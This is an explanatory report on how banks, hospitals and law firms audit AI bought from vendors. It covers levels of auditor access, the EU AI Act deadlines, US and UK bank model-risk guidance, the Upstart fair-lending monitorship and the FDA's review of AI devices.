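# Auditing third-party AI in finance, medicine and law: what auditors can inspect and what they miss

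## Who buys AI from whom, and who has to check it

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system against stated criteria, such as accuracy, equal treatment of different groups or compliance with a law, by someone other than its builders. Banks, insurers, hospitals, clinics and law firms particularly need these audits because much of the AI they use comes from other companies. A lender may buy a system that scores loan applicants, a hospital may buy one that summarises patient records, and a law firm may buy one that searches for precedents. The buyer answers to a regulator, a patient or a client for what the system does, but usually cannot see its code, its training data or its weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output.

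Supplying AI to a professional firm involves at least two roles. The vendor sells the finished product, and the model developer trained the underlying model. One company may fill both roles, but often the vendor rents its model from a developer and knows only a little more about it than the buyer does.

### One model, three buyers

In a hypothetical but typical case, a developer builds a general-purpose language model, which learns to write and answer questions by training on a very large body of text, and sells access to it over the internet. The developer knows what text the model was trained on, how its staff adjusted the model afterwards and which internal tests the model failed, but it knows very little about lending, hospital care or litigation.

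One vendor builds a lending product on this model. The language model extracts applicants' income and regular outgoings from their payslips and bank statements. A smaller model, which the vendor trained on past loans, turns those figures into a credit score. The vendor knows how it instructed the language model and which past loans it used. Unless it has run its own tests, it does not know how well the language model reads irregular bank statements, such as those of a self-employed plumber. The bank's loan officers see a score and a few stated reasons. But the bank also has data that neither company has on its own applicants and, some years later, on which of them repaid.

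A second vendor puts the same model into a hospital's record system, where it summarizes a long patient history in one page. This vendor knows which notes its software sends to the model and which it leaves out when the history is too long. The doctor sees the summary and could compare it with the full record, but the product is meant to save her that work. The hospital knows its local abbreviations and what later happened to the patient.

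The third vendor sells a research tool to a law firm. Its software searches a database of judgments and passes the best matches to the model, which writes an answer with citations. The lawyers know their client's facts and can look up every citation, but it is much harder for them to notice a judgment that the search missed.

So the developer knows how the model was made but sees few of its consequences, which the professional firm does see but can only guess at the causes of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the same division in AI generally, where models sit inside long chains of data collection, infrastructure and human decisions, developers often do not share how they gathered their data, and no single party sees the whole chain. If the bank's scores are too low for self-employed applicants, the cause may be misread statements,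 the vendor's choice of past loans or the bank's own data feed, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

Responsibility nevertheless stays with the professional firm. The loan applicant, the patient and the client deal with the firm and have usually never heard of the developer. The risks of a general product also depend on the firm's decisions about whether to buy it, which cases to use it for, and how far staff may rely on it. And a supervisor that licenses a bank can restrict that bank but has less power, or none, over a software company that supplies the bank through another vendor, so a duty passed on to that company would be harder to enforce. A contract can make the vendor pay the firm's losses, and the vendor may have legal duties of its own, but the lawyer still owes a duty to the client, and the hospital to the patient.

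### Who does the checking

Four parties may check the same product, and people use the word "audit" loosely for the work of all of them.

The professional firm does its own checks, before and during use, that the model works for its intended purpose. Bankers call this validation. The firm's staff know local conditions best, but they work for an organisation that has already chosen the product and may not welcome bad news.

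A hired auditor, such as an accountancy or a specialist testing company, works for either the firm or the vendor. An auditor paid by the vendor may see more, but on terms the vendor helps to set. Independence and scope are two of the five general weaknesses of algorithmic audits that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work by Raji and colleagues. The other three are the level of access, the professionalism of auditors, and the disclosure of methods and results.

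A certifier checks a product, or how a company manages its products, against a published standard and issues a certificate. In European product law, certifiers that a member state has designated to assess products before sale are called notified bodies. A hospital that buys a certified device relies on the certifier's assessment and does not repeat it.

A regulator may use its legal powers on the professional firm, the product or both. Some regulators place staff inside the firms they oversee. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, quotes a commenter who offered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as a model for AI oversight because it embeds a team in every major bank in the city. However, working inside a bank does not by itself give examiners access to a vendor's model.

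Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access that different checkers typically have. Internal teams can examine everything, trusted outside auditors and regulators have partial access, and independent researchers and ordinary users can only try the system and observe what it does. When a bank buys AI, the internal team with full access is the developer's. The bank's own validation staff are outsiders to the model, and their access is often closer to an independent researcher's.

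### What an auditor can see

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activations (the intermediate values that the model computes), and retrain or modify the model. Outside-the-box access, their own term, covers material about the model, including training data, code, documentation, internal test results and incident records. The table gives an invented example of each kind of access for each profession.

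| Access | Bank | Hospital | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit one loan application twice, changing only the postcode, and compare the scores | Enter a test record with a drug allergy and see whether the summary mentions it | Ask questions with settled answers and look up the citations |
| Grey-box | See the estimated probability of default behind a refusal | See the probability behind an alert that a patient is deteriorating | See how relevant the search tool rated each judgment |
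| White-box | Examine the weights to learn whether postcode stands in for ethnicity | Trace whether an X-ray model reacts to the lung or to a marker on the image | Retrain a copy to find out whether it has memorised confidential filings |
| Outside-the-box | Inspect the past loans that trained the score | Count the patients in the training data by age and sex | Read other customers' reports of invented cases |

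White-box access does not include outside-the-box access. An auditor who has every weight of a credit model cannot tell from them which loans it was trained on or why the vendor left some out. Both kinds of access come in degrees. Outside-the-box material ranges from a short "model card" with headline facts to a complete development record. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box access" for the form of grey-box access closest to white-box, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an intermediary but cannot copy it.

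Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, though less than the titles of their papers suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. This gives them evidence about the actual system, works whatever is inside it, and lets them repeat queries easily, which they could hardly do with a human loan officer. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more. Casper and colleagues argue that more is necessary wherever the stakes demand close scrutiny, mainly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and their choice of inputs affects the result. The NTIA says the access needed depends on what the audit is trying to find out. Inputs and outputs may be enough to learn whether a lending application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes, while some commenters thought that assessing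 the damage from malicious use of a powerful model would take far more. The NTIA's approach seems the most useful for finance, medicine and law.

From here on, a standard audit is a review of vendor documents plus tests of outputs, explanations and later performance, without access to internals or training data. It combines black-box testing with a small amount of outside-the-box material, usually whatever the vendor has chosen to write down. Casper and colleagues found much the same combination in early 2024. Developers who let outsiders examine their leading models offered black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. Two years later, Vadlamani and colleagues described companies as becoming more restrictive about data and model design, except for some developers who publish their models.

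### Why vendors keep models closed

Secrecy can be a convenience, but vendors and professional firms also have serious reasons for it.

One reason vendors limit what auditors can see is to protect trade secrets. A vendor's choice of data, its training method and its instructions to a rented model may be most of what it has to sell. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a vendor that shows its code to every customer's auditor risks losing that protection as well as its lead over competitors.

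Even if a vendor keeps a model's weights secret, a customer can copy much of its behaviour by sending it many questions and training a second model to imitate the answers. Answers that come with probabilities make copying easier, so vendors have a reason to refuse even grey-box access, which would reveal those probabilities. The risk of copying also gives vendors a reason to limit the number of queries, which restricts how much an honest auditor can test.

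Outside access also raises security concerns. The NTIA warns that it can endanger developers' controls against misuse. A fraudster who knew which patterns a bank's fraud-detection model flags could avoid them, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have leaked.

Auditors may also need confidential information that belongs to people outside the industry, such as patients and legal clients. To check whether a system discriminates, an auditor may need personal data about the people it judged; the NTIA gives the example of loan applicants. Sharing personal data is a bigger problem for a hospital that wants an outsider to test a summary tool on real patient records. Law firms have to protect privilege, the rule that keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client from an opponent. In some jurisdictions a client can lose that protection if the material goes to a third party,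 and the questions lawyers type into a research tool may reveal their strategy. A firm may therefore be unable to show an auditor the best evidence of how the tool performs in practice, however open the vendor is.

These are good reasons against publication, but weaker reasons against showing a model to a vetted auditor under controls like those described by the NTIA and by Casper and colleagues. Some companies have gone further and argued that outsiders don't need deeper access. Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, wrote that there would "always be better methods" of verifying performance than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. An auditor who tests a product without the vendor's consent may also be sued for breach of contract or of the terms of service.

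### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law covering all three professions, and it treats them unequally. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall mostly on the "provider", who puts the system on the market. In the invented case above, that would normally be the vendor. The professional firm is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

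| Use | Where the Act lists it | Who assesses compliance | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit | Annex III, point 5(b) | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | The provider under device law, usually with a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Helping a court to research or apply the law | Annex III, point 8(a) | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |

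The high-risk categories are narrower than their labels suggest. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* limits the credit entry to natural persons, so scoring a company falls outside it, and exempts fraud detection. In the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a score that a credit agency passes to a lender is high-risk, but a system that only values collateral or monitors existing loans is not. Some hospital software that is not a medical device is still high-risk, because Annex III also lists emergency patient triage.

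The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a system as high-risk if it drafts judgments or picks precedents by analysing the facts of a case. Transcription of hearings is not high-risk, and neither are most tools in a law firm. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 exclude systems that lawyers use because lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority. The guidelines are not binding, but on that reading the same research software could be high-risk when a judge uses it and not when a lawyer does.

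Self-assessment is the rule for AI used in credit and courts. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out an "internal control" procedure for both, without a notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps: the provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements of the EU AI Act, and verifies its design and development process. The resulting declaration gives a bank the vendor's own statement, subject to legal penalties, without an outside opinion. For medical devices, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that device law already requires.

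The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed duties that had been due in August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates, so as of December 2026 none of the high-risk duties yet binds vendors of credit scores, diagnostic software or court tools.

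The rules don't cover a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules for medical devices may change further. The Omnibus removed only machinery from Section A of Annex I, so medical devices remain there, but it requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where equivalent product rules can limit the Act's own requirements.

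The European Union also used the Omnibus to rewrite duties along the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. Failure to do so can lead to a fine. Separately, when someone else becomes the provider, for instance a bank that puts its own name on a high-risk product or repurposes a general system for credit scoring, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

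## How bank examiners handle models the bank did not build

Banks used statistical models to score borrowers long before they could buy language models, so their supervisors have years of experience with products whose workings the buyer cannot see. Supervisors use the term "model risk" for the risk that a bank will lose money because a model is wrong or because staff use a good model for something it was not built to do. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the same guidance in 2017.

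On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually cited as SR 26-2. The OCC's version is Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's covering note, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should look at credit scoring models, so OCC examiners now have to use the general guidance for those models too.

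### The guidance of April 2026

The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers credit scores but not spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules. How thoroughly a bank should check a model depends on what the bank uses it for and how much business relies on its output.

Validation has three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, is whether the model's design makes sense, which validators judge by examining its assumptions, its data and its developers' tests. For some models theory is little help, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept other methods, such as measuring which inputs drive the output or comparing the model with a different one. The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what later happened. The third, ongoing monitoring,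 checks whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, its customers or the market change. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it can't wait, the agencies suggest that it tell the relevant people about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

The agencies deal with bought models in two paragraphs. They concede that parts of a product may be proprietary and that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology it would have for a model built in-house, but they hold that the same principles apply. The bank, or an outsider it hires, should validate the product and understand its design, development data and performance. The bank should also keep comparing the outputs with real results and justify any changes it makes to fit the product to its own business.

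These two paragraphs do not fit together well. A bank cannot understand development data that the vendor withholds, and the agencies do not explain what it should do in that case. The 2011 guidance was firmer. It told banks to require evidence from vendors of how they had designed and tested the product. Where banks could not see the code, they were to rely more on varying the inputs and on comparing the model with others. The 2026 vendor section contains neither instruction, although the text elsewhere still includes comparison with other models as a general technique.

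The agencies also gave up most of their power to make banks follow the guidance. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not receive supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it. Under a footnote, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. This power has also narrowed. The OCC and the FDIC have cut back supervisory standards with a new rule on unsafe or unsound practices, according to the compliance company Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026). In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

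The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many models or very complex ones, or that have moved beyond traditional community banking. The threshold probably leaves out many of the banks that depend most on vendors, because small banks have fewer specialists to build their own models, though there is a case for sparing them the paperwork required of large banks.

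The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The questions covered oversight of vendors, the vendors' subcontractors, plans for failures, and whether the bank had a "kill switch".

### What a bank can learn about a score it cannot open

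Suppose a bank with $40 billion in assets buys a model that estimates the probability that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. The vendor supplies a technical summary and lets the bank run as many applications through the model as it likes, but does not share the code or training data. The bank wants to use the model for every personal loan it makes, so its validator should be thorough. The figures that follow are invented.

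She starts with conceptual soundness and reads the summary, which describes the types of input and, in general terms, the loans used for training. For comparison, she then builds a logistic regression, a simpler, standard model that adds up a few weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. She fits it to some of the bank's past loans, using six factors such as income, existing debt and missed payments, and tests both models on other loans. If the vendor's model separates good borrowers from bad no better than hers, the bank is paying for complexity it doesn't need. If it does much better, she cannot be sure why. The vendor may have found real patterns, or the score may depend on something she would object to if she could see it.

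Next she takes 500 real applications and changes one field at a time. Raising an applicant's income should not normally increase the predicted risk. If it does for some applicants, she can ask the vendor why. This test takes little effort and is often useful, but fields can combine in far more ways than she can try.

For outcomes analysis, she runs a back-test. The bank made 10,000 personal loans in 2023 and knows which of them defaulted within two years. She submits the old applications to the model as they stood when the bank received them, sorts the borrowers into fifths by predicted risk, and counts the defaults in each fifth.

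| Borrowers, by predicted risk | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 10 | 12 |
| Second fifth | 20 | 26 |
| Middle fifth | 40 | 52 |
| Fourth fifth | 70 | 95 |
| Highest fifth | 160 | 215 |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 400 |

The score puts borrowers in the right order, since observed defaults rise from each fifth to the next, but it predicts a quarter fewer defaults than occurred. Loans do not default independently of one another, because a rise in unemployment hits many borrowers at once. If they did, the standard deviation (the usual measure of random spread) of the total number of defaults would be at most √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and a shortfall of 100 would be far too large to be chance. As it is, the vendor's model may be at fault, or the bank may have lent just before a bad year.

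The bank could multiply every probability by 4/3, a type of correction bankers call an overlay. But suppose 1,000 of these loans went to self-employed people, for whom the score predicted 60 defaults and only 35 occurred. The overlay would fix the average but raise the prediction for this group to 80, making it less accurate. The validator will notice this only if she looks at the self-employed separately, and she can do that only if the bank's records identify them.

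Even a careful back-test has two limitations. The bank knows how its borrowers repaid but not how the applicants it refused would have done, so the test covers only the kind of people the bank was already lending to. The vendor may also have trained the score on the same loans, for example through records from a credit bureau. The test would then overstate how well the score performs on new borrowers, and the validator cannot rule this out without the training data.

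Loans made after the vendor finished training avoid the second problem, but the bank must wait two years for the results. Ongoing monitoring helps in the meantime. The validator can track missed payments in the first few months of each loan and watch for changes in the mix of applicants. She can also resubmit the same 500 applications every month. If their scores change, the vendor has probably altered the model, though she will not know how or why unless the vendor tells her.

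So the validator can learn a good deal about how the score performs but much less about why. She does not know which past loans the vendor left out when building the score, what it tried and rejected, or whether several harmless-looking fields together act as a proxy for race.

The validator also has limited power to get a fault corrected. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get things changed. The validator may have that influence inside the bank, but she has none over the vendor. The bank cannot order the vendor to retrain the model, but it can apply an overlay, use the score only for small loans or stop using it.

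### Generative AI and the OCC's "super intelligence" framework

A footnote to the April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as starting a payment, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance can therefore cover only part of a product. If a lending product combines a language model that reads bank statements with a credit score, the guidance covers the score but not the language model, even though misreading an applicant's income makes the score wrong too.

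The agencies still expect each bank to decide what controls such tools need. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors generative AI, and that banks can choose their answer but must have one. In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, particularly generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments but imposes no duties, so it could not by itself fill the gap in the guidance.

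On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework for OCC examiners to use when examining banks' use of "super intelligence" in ordinary business. The term comes from a recent executive order, and the OCC applies it to everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise" and "potential", so it includes ordinary customer-service chatbots. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance still covers the rest.

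The main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Examiners should ask how AI adds to the risks a bank already manages, such as bad loans or breaches of consumer law, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

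The framework has sixteen components. The four that bear most directly on bought systems are vendor risk, testing, documentation and auditability, and internal audit. The OCC groups these four under "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. This suggests that examiners will want such evidence for as long as the bank uses the product, and that documents from the time of purchase will not be enough.

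According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, how much a bank tests, how often, and how independent the testers are may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. A bank may also adapt its validation to a system's reliance on outside or continuously updated models, and to the fact that the same question can produce different answers on different days. This could lead a bank to test a vendor's language model more often because the vendor keeps changing it, or to accept a less thorough validation because the bank cannot inspect the model.

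The framework's wording is almost entirely permissive, listing what banks "may" document or "could" consider. Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no enforceable requirements or new supervisory expectations. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks usually follow such guidance closely anyway. A large bank will therefore probably prepare answers to the examiners' questions and press its vendors for the material. But nonbinding guidance gives the bank no new right to that material, and a vendor with many other customers can still refuse.

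### State examiners and the Bank of England

State regulators acted a few weeks before the OCC. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), released a resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies, Targeted News Service reported. The resource covers the generative systems that the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that it gives examiners a set of questions, a list of documents they may ask for and a scheme for sorting uses of AI by risk.

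State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, but most of these are small. The CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 of them with combined assets of $8.38 trillion, an average of about $2.4 billion each. The typical state bank is therefore far below the $30 billion at which the federal agencies expect their guidance to matter most. For such a bank, the state examiner's list of questions may be the most specific official guide to what to ask an AI vendor. The playbook also covers nonbank lenders, which the April guidance does not address.

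The Bank of England is stricter with the largest British banks. Its model risk principles (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage from weak models. Each bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework.

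SS1/23 covers more of the AI that banks buy than the American guidance does. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, while the American definition covers only quantitative estimates, and SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. A British bank should satisfy itself that a vendor's model has been validated to the same standard as the bank's own models. It should also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant to its business, and monitor the model against its own results. SS1/23 is a statement of expectations, not a rule, but it contains no promise that supervisors will overlook a bank that disregards it.

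The British approach assigns the burden better, because a bank that cannot get evidence from its vendor has fallen short of an expectation and has a reason to negotiate harder or buy elsewhere. However, it does not require the vendor to disclose anything, so a British validator in the worked example would have the same 500 applications and the same technical summary.

### What the Upstart monitors could see

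Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes what outsiders found when a company gave them much more access. Upstart runs a lending platform that banks and credit unions use to make consumer loans. Its model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early, partly from unusual data such as education. In February 2020 an advocacy group for student borrowers reported that applicants who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions paid more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December the company, the advocacy group and a civil rights organisation agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, which worked with two other firms, Sentrana and BLDS.

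Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the monitor reviewed Upstart's data and then chose the tests itself. The monitor called its level of access to the model and the underlying data unique. Under a more usual arrangement, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, required Upstart to supply documentation, give notice of significant changes to the model, and report the results of tests that Upstart ran on itself.

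The monitor, Relman Colfax, looked for two kinds of discrimination that American lending law distinguishes. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. A lender can do this indirectly through a "close proxy", a variable that helps to predict default only or mainly because it correlates with the characteristic. Relman Colfax found no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no sign that this was why they helped to predict repayment.

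The monitor, Relman Colfax, cautioned that this result did not rule out proxies for race. Inputs to a machine-learning model can combine into temporary variables that exist only inside the calculation, and one of these might stand in for race even though no single input does. The monitor's method did not test for this. Relman Colfax had the fullest access of any outsider in this account, but it still left open a question that the bank's validator could not answer either.

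Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender's model is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and either serves no legitimate business need or serves one that a less discriminatory model could also meet. This applies even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate and the model doesn't use a proxy for a protected trait. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, and that the difference was statistically and practically significant. Interest rates also differed somewhat for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but not by enough to reach the monitor's threshold for practical significance.

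Relman Colfax noted that such disparities are common in credit models and do not show a violation on their own. Because of the disparities, the monitor had to look for a less discriminatory alternative, and it found one that would probably have been viable. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor could not recommend that alternative. It asked Upstart to run the same search on its current and future models.

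Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two sides could not agree on when an alternative model performs well enough. Suppose the current model has an average prediction error of 5.0%, with a margin of 0.2 points either way because tests use a limited number of loans. An alternative has a measured error of 5.1% and approves more Black applicants. Under the monitor's approach, the alternative probably meets the business need as well, because 5.1% is within the current model's margin of error. Under the strictest opposing view, the alternative fails because its measured error is higher.

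Upstart argued that the monitor's method would make its models too much less accurate. The monitor disagreed, though it admitted that a court might side with the stricter view. Upstart's concern has some merit, because a lender that gave up a tenth of a point at every update could lose meaningful accuracy over several years. But the monitor's argument is stronger when the measured difference is smaller than the margin of error. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on exactly equal performance may rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, however elaborate its testing.

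The parties described the outcome in a joint release, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024). Upstart had offered its own alternative, which it claimed could substantially reduce the gap in approvals, but the monitor did not validate the claim. An Upstart executive welcomed what he called confirmation that the model did not lead to pricing disparities or include variables that implicated race, national origin, sex or age. Both statements are stronger than what the monitor wrote, and a bank that read only the vendor's summary would have missed the difference.

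A bank that buys a score could repeat part of this work by comparing approval rates between groups. On consumer loans other than mortgages, American lenders generally may not ask about race and usually have to estimate it from surnames and addresses. Searching for a less discriminatory version of the score is much harder, because someone has to rebuild the model with different inputs or settings and test it again. Without the vendor's help, the bank can only compare the score with rival products or with models its own staff build.

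### Disparate impact after the federal retreat

American lenders have less reason to make that search now than when the Upstart monitorship ended in March 2024. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. That November the CFPB began work on removing disparate impact from its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. By September 2026 the CFPB, the housing department and the Federal Trade Commission had all taken steps to retreat from disparate impact, according to Ncontracts.

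The agencies cannot repeal the statutes, however. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. It has never decided whether they can do so under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the relevant law for most personal loans, including the kind priced by Upstart's model. The federal retreat therefore most affects the kind of lending that the monitor examined.

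Some states have done the opposite. Ncontracts reports that Illinois added disparate impact to its own law in August 2026. A bank that lends in several states may therefore have an examiner who no longer asks about unequal approval rates, yet still be subject to a state law that forbids them.

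## How medical AI is checked before sale and inside hospitals

Unlike a credit score, AI that counts as a medical device in the United States or the European Union often needs a regulator's clearance or a certifier's approval before it can be sold. The hospital may then check how it performs on its own patients. Some products in use have had only one of these checks, or neither, because American law exempts much of the software that advises doctors, and hospitals differ widely in how much testing they can do.

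### What the maker shows the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including those that consist only of software. Most makers of AI devices use the 510(k) route, where they must show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Makers of lower-risk products without a predicate can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

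A hypothetical product might mark possible bleeding on head CT scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. Its maker would describe the software and its intended use to the FDA, compare it with an earlier product of the same kind, and report how it performed on, say, 400 scans labelled by independent radiologists. The maker would also submit documents on software design, cybersecurity and the instructions for users. FDA reviewers can ask questions and demand more tests, but they generally judge the maker's evidence rather than run the model on their own scans.

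The FDA sees far more outside-the-box material than a hospital does, but it does not usually examine the model's internals. It clears a product when it finds the maker's evidence adequate for the stated use. A hospital with different scanners cannot tell from the clearance how accurate the product will be there, and under 510(k) the maker usually does not have to show that patients do better with the product than without it.

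A maker that retrains its model normally needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

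The maker of the bleeding detector might plan to retrain it every year on images from new types of scanner. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed test set, with no more false alarms than the old version. If a new version passes, the maker can release it without going back to the FDA. The plan would not cover a version that fails the test or one that also looks for skull fractures. This is a sensible way to let a product improve, but a hospital may run a version whose test results no FDA reviewer has seen. The hospital therefore needs to know which version it has and when the maker last changed it.

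European makers of all but the lowest-risk devices go through a notified body, which they choose and pay. The notified body audits the maker's quality management system, reviews technical documentation (on a sample basis for many products), and returns for regular surveillance audits. European law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, so hospitals often have less public information about European AI software than about American products. From August 2028, under the AI Act, the notified body will also be able to request the training data and, if other ways of checking have failed, the trained model.

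### What the public summaries contain

The FDA keeps the full submission confidential but publishes a summary. For many hospitals, this summary is the only evidence about a device that the vendor's sales staff did not select. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined how much a reader could learn from these summaries. They searched 1,105 summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025 for keywords such as "bias" and "robustness", and checked the results by hand. They excluded 586 that contained no evidence relevant to their criteria, and seven reviewers scored the other 519 on six principles from an international guideline for medical AI.

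Salih and colleagues report their percentages as shares of the 519. The last column of the table shows them recalculated over all 1,105 summaries, counting the excluded ones as having no evidence.

| Principle | What counted as evidence | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, estimates of uncertainty, or results with noisy, missing or varied data | 57.6% | 27.1% |
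| Universality | Validation at several institutions or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Usability tests, clinicians' feedback or fit with clinical work | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups, or steps to reduce bias | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Origins of data and model, logging or continuing evaluation | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Interpretable output, such as highlighted regions of an image | 3.5% | 1.6% |

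No summary had evidence for all six principles, and 128 of the 519 had evidence for none. If the excluded summaries are counted, the share with no evidence rises to about 65%. The scoring was also fairly generous, since a single comparison between subgroups could earn a positive score for fairness no matter how few patients it included.

Salih and colleagues found no significant link between the year a device was cleared and the chance that its summary covered at least three principles. However, the share of analysed summaries with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. Salih and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 692 devices, in which only 3.6% of summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients used for validation.

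These figures cover only what the public summaries report. A maker may have tested its product on older women and given the FDA the results, but left those results out of the summary. A hospital reading the summary cannot tell whether the maker omitted the test or nobody ran it.

### Decision support that needs no FDA review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's current guidance on which software qualifies. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, so the bleeding detector remains a device. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, and advise a health professional. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the software must let the professional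 independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

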